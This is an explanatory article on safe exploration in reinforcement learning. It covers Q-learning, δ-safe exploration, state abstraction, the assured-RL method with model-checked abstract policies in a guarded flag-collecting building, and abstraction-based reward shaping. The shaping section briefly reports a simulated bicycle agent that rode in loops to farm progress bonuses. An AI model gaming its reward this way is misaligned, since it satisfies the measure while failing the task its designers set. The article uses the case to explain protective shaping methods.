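# Abstraction-Guided Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

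## Why would a learning agent need a coarse model of its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Some errors, such as crashing a helicopter or letting a robot fall down a staircase, are too damaging to learn from. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can gather the experience it needs without making such errors.

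Abstraction-guided methods give the agent a small, simplified model of its environment before learning begins. The model is like a floor plan that shows which rooms connect and where the open stairwell is, but leaves out the furniture. Engineers can use this model to calculate where the agent may go and which way the goal lies, while the agent learns the details by practice.

### How trial-and-error learning works

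Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s,a,s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s,a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a robot in a building, the state might be its map coordinates, and the actions might be steps north, south, east or west.

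A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows T and R can compute that policy without moving a robot, but a reinforcement learning agent starts without knowing them.

Q-learning is a classic way to do it. For every state and action the agent keeps a number Q(s,a), its current estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. Suppose a step earns reward r and leads to s′. The agent then makes this update, with the maximum running over all actions a′ available in s′:

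Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between what the step now seems to be worth and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one update. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, every estimate starts at zero, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for entering a certain room. The first entry raises the estimate for the final step to 0.1. The estimate for the step before it rises only on the next attempt, to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099. Each attempt extends the reward's effect on the estimates by only one step further back, so the agent needs many attempts.

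The agent also needs to vary its actions, because if it always repeats the one that looks best, it may never find a better one. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, a 2017 conference paper by Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, states that Q-learning is certain to reach an optimal policy when the agent visits every state infinitely many times and the learning rate meets suitable conditions. In practice, the agent usually gets close enough after a finite number of attempts.

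"Every state" includes the hazards, meaning the states or events that the agent must avoid under the safety requirement. Before the robot's first fall, the Q-value of stepping into the stairwell is zero, the same as for any other untried step, and only a fall changes it. The risk remains even after the robot has found good actions elsewhere. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the robot passes a spot where one of its four moves is fatal. The random choice alone picks the fatal move with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 per visit. Over 100 visits, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%.

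### When mistakes cannot be undone

A coarse model matters little if someone picks the robot up after each fall and puts it back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that exploration algorithms with strong guarantees tend to assume an ergodic MDP, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Most physical systems violate this assumption and would break long before the agent had explored much. A novice flying a model helicopter allows for this by keeping it low enough to land safely if it is shut down.

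Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities, so this probability is averaged over its beliefs about them, using the same return policy for every possibility. One of their examples shows why the return policy must be the same. An agent considers two environments equally likely, and from a certain state the only way back is up in one and left in the other. A way back certainly exists, but the agent does not know which it is, so entering that state is unsafe.

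Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that is easier to compute with. Their algorithm replaces the agent's range of beliefs with one averaged MDP and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain. It then solves two tractable problems, first finding the best way to return home from each state and then the best exploration policy that preserves the ability to return. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies don't meet it, so the agent may explore less well than it could have.

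Another of their examples is relevant to any method that forbids actions. In a small MDP, the same state-action pair occurs in one policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and in another that is certain to end in a dead end. The policies differ in what the agent does afterwards and how often it takes the risk, which a fixed list of forbidden state-action pairs cannot capture.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

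Moldovan and Abbeel's method requires the agent to infer something about an action before trying it, so its beliefs must link its uncertainties about different parts of the environment. This need extends beyond their algorithm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a simple case called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Testing an action risks permanent low reward, while ignoring it risks missing permanent high reward, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reports negative results for a much wider class of environments without the ergodicity assumption, and concludes that the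 difficulty is fundamental and will not fade as AI improves.

The agent therefore needs outside help. One option is a mentor it can ask. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do well this way while asking less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The other option is to give the agent knowledge from the start, which can take several forms.

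*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that the agent starts with a set of states known to be safe. Each state has an unknown safety score, which changes smoothly from place to place and must stay above a threshold. If a robot has established that its present spot scores at least 3 points above the threshold, and the score cannot change by more than 1 point per metre, then it knows that every spot within 3 metres is safe without having been there. The algorithm lets the agent enter such a state only if it can both reach it and get back from it through safe states. With high probability, the agent ends up exploring everything it could have reached safely, to within a set accuracy. The algorithm also needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which solves a large linear program at every step.

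The assumptions are demanding, though. The agent has to know in advance where each move leads, and the outcome can't be random. The assumption that safety changes smoothly also fails at a staircase, where the floor is safe up to the edge. Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety score as a case where safety is impossible without prior knowledge.

Another form of prior knowledge is a fallback policy, a cautious way of behaving that is already known to be safe, though not very productive. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires this policy to respect the safety constraint under every version of the environment's dynamics that the agent initially considers possible. Engineers can obtain such a policy from recorded data, demonstrations or a simulator. The policy gives the agent a safe way to act, but it does not by itself describe what would happen if the agent acted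 differently.

A coarse model is more like a map, recording which regions connect, roughly how dangerous each passage is, and where the goal lies. People often have this knowledge already, and it works for hazards with sharp edges. Mason and colleagues, who build their method on a coarse model, state that without any information about the environment, no constraint could be ensured while the agent explores.

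### From coordinates to rooms

Suppose a robot moves from square to square on a map of a building. The lobby is 10 by 10 squares, with an office to the north and an open stairwell to the east, behind a doorway two squares wide. The ground MDP is the full process of moving between squares. The abstraction map, φ, assigns each ground state to an abstract state, here each square to its room, so all 100 lobby squares become the single abstract state "lobby".

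To get an MDP over rooms, one also needs transition probabilities and rewards for them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, use weighted averages, which are the common choice. Each ground state s gets a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, and the weights within any one abstract state add up to 1. Writing s̄ for an abstract state, the formulas are

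R̄(s̄,a) = Σ w(s) · R(s,a), summing over all s with φ(s) = s̄

T̄(s̄,a,s̄′) = Σ w(s) · Σ T(s,a,s′), summing over all s with φ(s) = s̄ and all s′ with φ(s′) = s̄′

With equal weights, each lobby square has weight 1/100. A step east leads into the stairwell only from the two squares at the doorway, so T̄(lobby, east, stairwell) = 2 × 1/100 = 0.02.

That 0.02 is an average that is true of no single square in the lobby, since the probability is 1 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else. The average also depends on how the squares are weighted. If a robot spends half its time at the doorway, weighting the squares by time spent gives 0.5. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026, manuscript dating from 2021), Vereecken, Dickens and Russo stress that one abstraction map therefore allows many different abstract MDPs. They also show that merging states can destroy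 the Markov property. In their example, the same action from the same merged state leads with certainty to one of two places, depending on what the agent did just before. The conditions for a valid abstraction determine when such an average is good enough for safety. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues prove that the average alone guarantees nothing about the probabilities in the original model.

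Part of the trouble is that "one step east" is too small an action for a model made of rooms, where "go to the office" fits better. Such a high-level action is called an option. It consists of the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, concentrate on options that begin in one block of ground states and end as soon as the agent leaves that block, which the robot does by passing through a door. The averaging formulas still apply with an option o in place of the action a, as in Mason and colleagues' paper and in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (2021). T(s,o,s′) is then the probability that the option, started in s, ends in s′. If the robot can walk to the office door from anywhere in the lobby, the abstract probability of reaching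 the office by "go to the office" is 1, whatever the weights.

An abstract policy picks an action or option for each abstract state. Abel and colleagues, who work without options, apply it to the ground MDP by the rule π(s) = π̄(φ(s)), so the agent takes the same action in every ground state of a group. In the lobby, the robot would move in the same direction from all 100 squares. With options, the abstract policy can prescribe "from the lobby, go to the office" and the agent can learn the individual moves. Cipollone and colleagues describe which ground actions an abstract action should correspond to as the main unanswered question of the field. The choice matters for safety because one route to the office may run along the edge of the stairs and another may not.

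### Blocking or steering, during learning or after

Once an abstract policy rules out the stairwell, the engineer can use it in two ways. One is restriction, which removes actions from the agent's choices. In the example, the engineer deletes "east" at the two doorway squares. This removes only 2 of the lobby's 400 combinations of square and move, and the robot cannot step into the stairwell even when it moves at random. Mason and colleagues restrict their agents this way and accept that they may exclude the best policy in the full environment.

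Guidance leaves every action available but changes which ones the agent is likely to try, for instance by adding a small reward for progress towards the office. If the coarse model is wrong, the agent can still discover the error and act against the model, which a restricted agent cannot do. But guidance is weak protection against a fatal action. If it cuts the probability of a random step into the stairwell from 0.025 to 0.0025 per visit, the chance of a fall still reaches 92%, after 1,000 visits instead of 100. The literature does not always distinguish guidance from restriction. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes the "restraining bolt" technique as steering the learning process by restricting unsafe behaviour.

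Safety requirements also differ in when they must hold. An agent is safe during learning if every policy it runs in training meets the requirement, and safe after learning if only the final policy does. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field's goal as satisfying the constraints in both training and deployment. The guarantees from Moldovan and Abbeel and from Turchetta and colleagues apply during exploration. A constrained MDP, which caps the expected total of some cost, can express either kind of safety, depending on whether the cap applies to every training policy or only the final one.

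Restricting an agent's actions does not by itself ensure safety during learning. Mason and colleagues remove actions from the first episode onwards, yet they state that their safety requirements are assured only if the agent learns for long enough to find an optimal policy. This is because of their coarse model. In one test environment, a building with security cameras at some doorways, the model gives each of these doorways the detection risk at its best-hidden crossing point. The agent has to find that point by practice, and until it does, it runs a higher risk than the one the researchers checked. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* that existing approaches inherently struggle to ensure safety from learning through to operation. To keep live exploration to a minimum, their agent learns its policy from recorded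 data and, once in use, cautiously adjusts only a few parameters.

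## How is a verified abstract policy turned into limits on where the agent may go?

Mason and colleagues called their 2017 method assured reinforcement learning (ARL). An engineer first builds an abstract MDP from what people already know about the environment. A program then searches this model for abstract policies that meet the safety requirements, and the user picks one. The agent then learns in the ground environment as usual, except that it cannot select actions that contradict the chosen policy.

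ARL therefore runs its checks before the agent starts learning. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the opposite order, in which a solver examines a policy after training and produces a guarantee, a counterexample or a list of unsafe regions. According to the survey, such guarantees have become harder to provide as policies have grown larger and more expressive. ARL avoids this difficulty because its model checker only handles a small model, but the result applies to the trained agent only if the agent behaves as that model predicts.

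### The guarded building

ARL's main test adapts an older benchmark in which an agent collects flags in a building. The building has two halls (A and B), five rooms (A to E) and six flags (A to F). The agent starts in hall A and finishes at a goal area beyond room D. Mason and colleagues added security cameras at four doorways, and the mission ends at once if a camera detects the agent. The risk depends on where in the doorway the agent crosses:

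| Doorway | In direct view | In partial view | Hidden | Flags behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall A – room A | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | A |
| Hall B – room B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| Hall B – room C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | C |
| Room C – room E | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 | E and F |

The agent faces the same risk leaving a room as entering it. Flag D is in room D, which has no camera and which the agent must pass through to reach the goal anyway.

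The owners of an expensive robot would want it back, but a robot that takes no risks will collect very few flags. Mason and colleagues therefore require the agent to reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and to collect more than two flags before it gets there. They state that engineers cannot achieve this by writing both requirements into the reward, because the agent tries to maximize its reward, not keep it within a range. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, 2018), the doctoral thesis with the fuller account of ARL, makes the weaker claim that writing the requirements into the reward cannot guarantee success.

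### Stage 1: a model with 448 states

A ground state records which square the agent is on and which flags it holds. Six flags allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the 14,976 ground states correspond to 234 squares. The abstract MDP replaces the squares with five rooms and two halls, which gives 7 × 64 = 448 abstract states. It must keep the flags because the second requirement depends on them. The engineer can leave out the agent's exact position within a room because it affects neither requirement.

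Options such as "go to room D" replace steps north, south, east and west. From hall A the agent can go to room A, room D or hall B, and from hall B it can go to hall A, room B or room C. From room C it can go to hall B or room E, and from room D it can go to hall A or the goal. The other three rooms have one door each, so the agent has only one option there.

The model contains only the hidden-view risk for each guarded doorway, and in it the agent collects a room's flags as soon as it enters. The engineer therefore has to know which flags are in which room, but not where in the room they are. For example, if the agent has no flags and takes the option "go from hall A to room A", it reaches room A and collects flag A with probability 0.94, and is captured with probability 0.06.

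A model checker also needs the requirements in a formal language. Mason and colleagues use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for statements about how likely events are over time. The two requirements become

P≥0.75 [ F goal ]

R>2 [ F goal ]

The engineer attaches the label "goal" to the abstract states in the goal area, and F means "eventually". The first formula means that the probability of eventually reaching a goal state is at least 0.75. The second means that R, the expected reward the agent accumulates along the way, must exceed 2. Writing "=?" in place of a bound, as in P=? [ F goal ], makes the model checker calculate the value.

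PCTL can also express conditions on order and time. The formula P≥0.95 [ ¬RoomA U goal ], where U means "until" and ¬ means "not", requires a probability of at least 0.95 that the agent reaches the goal without entering room A first. F≤20 sets a deadline of 20 steps. All of these requirements are about probabilities or averages. The first requirement in the guarded building allows a camera to catch the agent on a quarter of its missions, which is much weaker than requiring that the agent never enter a hazard.

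### Stage 2: searching for acceptable policies

An abstract policy fixes one option for each of the 64 flag combinations in each of the four places where there is a choice, for a total of 4 × 64 = 256 settings. The halls offer three options each, and rooms C and D offer two each, so there are (3 × 3 × 2 × 2)⁶⁴, or about 4 × 10⁹⁹, possible policies.

There are too many policies to check them all, so Mason and colleagues drew 10,000 at random. Once a policy has fixed every setting, only chance determines what happens next, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM then calculates the goal probability and the expected reward from the chain's states instead of estimating them from simulated missions, so the results are exact for the abstract model.

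Checking one policy took about 0.27 seconds on average, and the whole search took 45 minutes. The search kept 14 policies that met both requirements. The first was the 47th that PRISM checked, and the last was the 1,762nd. According to Mason, later acceptable policies were discarded because each had the same goal probability and reward as one of the 14.

Such duplicates are common because most of the 256 settings have no effect on a given policy. If the agent always fetches flag D first, it will never stand in hall B holding only flag A, so the policy's choice there makes no difference. There are therefore far fewer than 10⁹⁹ distinct routes.

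### Choosing among the policies

Reaching the goal more often conflicts with collecting more reward, so none of the 14 policies is best at both. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. ARL discards every dominated policy, leaving the Pareto front. The user then chooses from these policies by deciding how much risk the extra flags are worth.

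Mason and colleagues selected three policies for the next stage. The last column below shows a route, reconstructed from the camera risks, that reproduces each pair of values.

| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward | Flags on a matching route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 | D, then B or C |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 | D, then B and C |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 | D, then C, E and F |

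Policy C must pass through four guarded doorways undetected, so its probability of reaching the goal is 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78. A route that fetches flag D and then flag A has a goal probability of 0.88, calculated the same way, and earns 2.82. Policy A is better on both measures, so it dominates this route.

Policy A also shows a slip in how the requirement was translated into a formula. The model gives one point per flag and one point for reaching the goal. Policy A reaches the goal with probability 0.90, so 0.90 of its expected reward comes from the goal, and it collects only 1.95 flags on average. It satisfies the formula R>2 [ F goal ] but not the 2017 paper's wording, "collect more than two flags". Mason's thesis rewords the requirement as an expected reward greater than 2, which matches the formula. A model checker can only check the formula it is given, so someone has to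 make sure that the formula means what the owners want.

### Stage 3: deleting actions

The chosen policy now has to become a restriction on single steps. Mason's thesis gives an exact rule. Writing φ for the abstraction map, π̄ for the abstract policy and T̄ for the abstract transition function, ARL deletes action a in ground state s if a can lead to some state s′ for which

φ(s′) ≠ φ(s) and T̄(φ(s), π̄(φ(s)), φ(s′)) = 0.

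The first condition does not restrict movement within a room. The second applies to steps into another room, and it holds when the option the policy prescribes never leads to that room.

Suppose the policy never lets the agent enter room A. The square (5,9) lies just north of the starting square, and one more step north leads through the doorway into room A. That step changes the abstract state, and the option the policy prescribes from hall A never ends in room A, so both conditions hold and ARL removes "north" from the agent's choices on that square. The agent can still move north elsewhere in the hall.

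Because the abstract state includes the flags, the same doorway can be closed at first and open later. On the route that matches policy C, the way from hall A to hall B stays closed until the agent has fetched flag D. In the model, the agent receives a room's flags on entry, but the real agent has to find them after it enters. Comparing abstract states literally would therefore block even the correct doorway. The rule has to be read as comparing rooms, which fits Mason's description of the agent's exploration as restricted only by which rooms it can enter.

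The engineer who sets up the deletions must also know which ground steps can cross from one room to another, although the agent may start without any knowledge of the ground MDP. This is easy for a building with fixed doorways and reliable movement. The rule becomes more restrictive for a robot that sometimes slips sideways, because it deletes any action with even a tiny chance of taking the robot through the wrong door.

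The agent learns as before within these limits. It has to find the flags inside the rooms, the paths between doorways and the best-hidden spot at each doorway it uses. It also has to learn to make progress toward the goal. Deleting actions rules out wrong turns, but reaching the goal also depends on how the agent uses the actions it has left. For example, it could walk in circles in hall A forever without taking a forbidden step.

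### What the restricted agents achieved

Mason and colleagues trained agents under each of the three policies, and others with no restriction. They repeated every training experiment five times and evaluated the final policies over 10,000 runs. Without a restriction, the agent reached the goal with probability 0.72 and earned an average reward of 4.01. That probability, with a standard error of 0.0073, was about four standard errors below the required 0.75.

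The restricted agents matched the model checker's figures for their policies to the published precision: 0.90 and 2.85 under policy A, 0.81 and 3.62 under policy B, and 0.78 and 4.50 under policy C. All three satisfied both formulas. The agent under policy C also did better than the unrestricted agent on both measures. It could do so with fewer actions to choose from because the unrestricted agent had still not found the best policy, despite far more training.

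The close match is evidence that the agents found the hidden spots in the doorways and followed the intended routes. It is little evidence of how well ARL would work in a real building, because the simulated cameras had exactly the detection probabilities that the engineers had put into the model. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues list the accuracy of the abstract model as one of ARL's two main assumptions. The other is that the model contains everything relevant.

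### Two methods that change what the agent optimises

The 2018 thesis also compares ARL with other approaches to safe reinforcement learning. Mason considered eight, but only two suited the test tasks. Moldovan and Abbeel's method, for example, was unsuitable because it requires that the agent can return to where it came from, and a mission in the guarded building ends permanently when the agent reaches the goal.

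An agent that learns by the worst-case criterion looks for the policy whose worst possible outcome is as good as possible, however unlikely that outcome is. It therefore treats even a 5% risk of capture on a route past a camera as certain capture. In all five runs the agent reached the goal directly and earned a reward of 1, which meets the first requirement but not the second. It even ignored flag D, which it could have collected at no risk.

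Risk-sensitive learning is less extreme. It changes the Q-learning update so that the agent reacts more strongly to steps that turn out worse than expected and less strongly to steps that turn out better. A number k sets the strength of the effect, where k = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and negative values make the agent seek risk. Mason tried a range of values:

| Value of k | Probability of reaching the goal | Mean reward |
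| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 0.47 | 4.37 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 3.93 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.80 | about 3.4 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.88 and 0.89 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.0 |

The agent met both requirements with k from 0.2 to 0.7, so this task does not strictly need an abstract model, but the results were somewhat worse than ARL's. With k between 0.2 and 0.5, the agent nearly matched policy B (0.81 and 3.62). No acceptable value of k gave a reward close to policy C's 4.50.

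Mason mainly objects that the engineer can't tell from the task which k to use, and so has to guess a value, train an agent from start to finish, measure how safe it is and try again. With a real robot, every wrong guess would mean another training run with all the dangerous actions still available. In ARL the trial and error takes place inside the model checker, where rejecting a bad policy takes a quarter of a second.

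The comparison favours ARL in one respect, because the engineers gave it the building's layout, the hidden-view camera risks and the rooms that held the flags. The other two methods had only the reward to learn from. At least part of ARL's advantage must come from this extra knowledge, but the experiments don't show how much.

### What random search and fixed choices can miss

Random search with 10,000 samples seems to have found the best trade-offs available in the guarded building, policies A, B and C. This conclusion comes from going through the sets of rooms that an agent can visit while keeping its probability of reaching the goal at 0.75 or more.

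This result depended partly on luck. The route that matches policy C depends on nine of the 256 settings, five with three possible values and four with two. A random policy gets all nine right with probability 1 in 3,888 (3⁵ × 2⁴). A sample of 10,000 policies would therefore miss the route about 8% of the time, and the user would never learn that a reward of 4.50 was possible. Each further choice along a route divides the probability by two or three, so in a larger building random search would soon stop finding the good routes.

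Mason acknowledges that if a search finds no acceptable policy, the engineer cannot tell whether none exists or the search was too short. For a single requirement, PRISM can resolve this by calculating the highest probability that any policy achieves. For combinations of requirements, Mason recommends keeping the abstract model as small as possible and replacing random search with a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates from the best ones so far.

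Even a perfect search would not obtain all the available reward. Under the abstract model's way of counting reward, an agent that collects all six flags and always crosses at the hidden spots earns about 5.7 on average, compared with 4.50 for policy C. But it reaches the goal only 62% of the time, and the owners asked for 75%, so ARL is right to exclude it.

ARL also excludes some policies that the owners would accept, because each of its abstract policies fixes one choice for each abstract state. Suppose the agent followed policy C on six missions out of ten, and on the other four also fetched flag B on its way back. Over many missions, it would reach the goal just over 75% of the time and average a reward of about 4.76, which satisfies both formulas and beats policy C on reward. ARL's search space doesn't include this behavior because the agent would have to choose differently in the same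 abstract state from one mission to the next.

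## How can a coarse model steer the agent towards its goal?

Deleting actions keeps an agent out of the wrong rooms, but the agent still has to find its goal by trial and error, and in many tasks it is rewarded only when it reaches the goal. Engineers usually guide it with reward shaping, which adds small bonuses and penalties to the reward so that the agent gets feedback long before it first succeeds. A coarse model is a convenient basis for these adjustments because it shows roughly how far each region is from the goal.

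### From room values to bonuses

Suppose a robot has to go from the lobby through an office and then a library to reach a storeroom. The engineer gives the abstract MDP a reward of 1 for entering the storeroom and a discount factor of 0.9 per door. Solving this small model gives each room a value, the discounted reward that the best abstract policy earns from there. The library gets 1, the office 0.90 and the lobby 0.81. The storeroom gets 0 because the robot can earn no more reward there.

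These values serve as a potential, written Φ. Every ground state takes the value of its room, and each step from s to s′ earns a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

F(s,s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor of the ground MDP. With γ = 0.99, stepping from the lobby into the office earns 0.99 × 0.90 − 0.81 = +0.081. Stepping back earns 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.098. A step that stays inside the lobby earns −0.008.

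The robot now learns something before it first reaches the storeroom. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step into the office raises the estimate for that step to 0.0081, even if the robot gets no further on that attempt.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Carelessly chosen bonuses of this kind are risky. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. The robot could do the same if it earned 0.081 for entering the office and lost nothing for leaving. Walking back and forth forever would earn about 4.07 in discounted reward, while reaching the storeroom earns at most 1.

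The potential prevents this because leaving costs at least as much as entering earns. After one round trip between lobby and office, the robot has lost about 0.016. The same cancellation happens on every path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and each later pair of neighboring brackets cancels in the same way, leaving a total of γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the robot takes one step per room from the lobby to the storeroom, its bonuses are 0.081, 0.09 and −1, which after discounting add up to exactly −0.81. A path to the storeroom with ten detours gives the same total, since Φ is 0 there. On a path that never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total is again −Φ(s₀).

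Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for any potential, even a badly wrong one. They also proved a kind of converse, that any other bonus may make a worse policy optimal unless we know more about the MDP.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that an agent that starts with each Q(s,a) raised by Φ(s) and gets no bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets them. The coarse model therefore supplies the agent's first guesses about how good each state is, and experience gradually replaces them.

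### One good route or many

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how soon an agent will find it. Several researchers tested whether an abstract model speeds up the search. In *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, Marthi (2007) started from a given grouping of states and a given set of options. His method learns where each option leads, solves the resulting abstract MDP, and uses its values as the potential. He reported significantly faster learning.

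*Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2008) reports a case where this goes wrong, in an earlier version of the flag-collecting building without the cameras. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, in proportion to the flags it has brought, and the episode ends there. It can easily settle for a short trip with one flag.

One study compared two potentials built from the same knowledge of which rooms connect and which flags they hold. One was the value function of the abstract MDP. The other came from a single plan, computed by a standard planning program, that visits the rooms in a good order. This potential is the number of the plan step that the agent has reached. If the agent leaves the plan, it keeps the potential of the last plan state it visited, so it receives no penalty for looking elsewhere.

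The first learner was SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Without shaping, it did not learn to collect more than one flag in any of ten runs. With shaping from the plan, it learned to collect all six, though not in every run. It did worse with the abstract MDP's values than with a crude potential that just counted flags.

Grzes and Kudenko looked for the reason in the early episodes of one run. The agent guided by the abstract MDP had entered 202 abstract states, compared with 106 for the agent that followed the plan. The abstract values rise along many routes to the goal, so the agent tried many of them and learned none well. The short route with one flag gave a reward quickly, and the agent settled on it. One run is weak evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits the results with the second learner, DynaQ. DynaQ builds its own model of the environment and learns from simulated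 steps between real ones, so it needs fewer visits to learn a route. It collected 5.4 flags on average even without shaping, and all six in all ten runs with the plan. With DynaQ, the abstract MDP's values were also among the potentials that gave the fastest learning.

A single plan can mislead the agent if it relies on something false. When the plan included a door that did not exist, SARSA failed badly, while DynaQ still came close to the best solution. Missing knowledge did less harm, because when the building had a shortcut the planner didn't know about, the agent found it and earned a larger bonus for skipping steps.

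### Several layers of abstraction

A more abstract model is easier to solve, but its values are less useful for shaping (*Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). A room-level potential gives the agent no direction inside a room because every square there has the same value, such as 0.81 in the lobby. One solution, proposed by Grzes and Kudenko in *Multigrid Reinforcement Learning with Reward Shaping* (2008), is to let the agent learn the potential during training.

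*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses a stack of several models instead. The top layer might contain regions of a building, the next one grid squares, and the bottom one the robot's exact position, heading and speed. The agent learns the top layer first, and the values it learns there become the potential for the layer below, and so on down to the ground MDP.

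Their method also deals with a gap in the theorem. Researchers normally limit the length of training episodes, and when time runs out, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) has not shrunk to zero and can change which policy is best. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode fixes this. But if the only reward is at the goal, every failed episode then has the same total, whether the robot stopped in the room next to the goal or never left its starting room.

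Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the leftover. In one of their tests, an episode lasts at most 70 steps and γ is 0.98, so γ⁷⁰ is about 0.24. An episode that times out in a room valued 0.90 then scores about 0.02 more than one that times out in a room valued 0.81. To get the right policy, they train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns only from the original reward and provides the final policy.

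The first tests used two grid maps, where each move had a 4% chance of being replaced by a random one. On the four-room map, ordinary Q-learning did about as well as the shaped version. On the eight-room map, Q-learning did not converge within 300,000 steps, while the shaped agent converged steadily, even counting the steps it spent on the abstract model. It also learned faster than delayed Q-learning, an algorithm with proven limits on its learning time. Each learning curve averaged ten runs. Resetting the potential to zero at the end of each episode made the shaped agent learn noticeably more slowly.

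The third test used all three layers. A simulated robot had to go to two rooms in order, enter each one if its door was open, and interact with anyone inside. Over five runs, a neural-network learner did better with shaping than without it. For this test, the plotted policy was trained on the shaped reward, which the convergence proof does not cover.

The eight-room model was also tested with false connections, including a direct passage to the goal from a region that had none. Learning slowed, but the agent still found the right policy, and even the worst model was more useful than none.

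A further theorem bounds how much reward the agent would lose by following the best policy for the shaped reward instead of the best policy for the task:

loss ≤ 2N(d + γν) / (1 − γ)²

N is the number of abstract states. The number d measures how much the two policies differ in their chances of reaching each neighbouring room after a given number of steps. The number ν measures how much the ground states just across a boundary between rooms differ in value, and it is 0 if each pair of rooms shares a single doorway. The theorem shows what makes a good abstraction, but its bound is a poor guide to actual losses. With eight rooms and γ = 0.98, the bound is 40,000 × d even when ν is 0. No policy in these tasks can lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only if d is below 0.000025.

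### Plans written by language models

Until recently, a person had to supply the abstract model or plan. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (2025) still takes this approach, and reports better scaling and generalisation than earlier hierarchical methods. *Logic-based Task Representation and Reward Shaping in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi, 2025) starts from a task written in temporal logic. A program converts the task into an automaton, a kind of flow chart of its stages. The automaton and a given set of options then help several agents learn faster at once.

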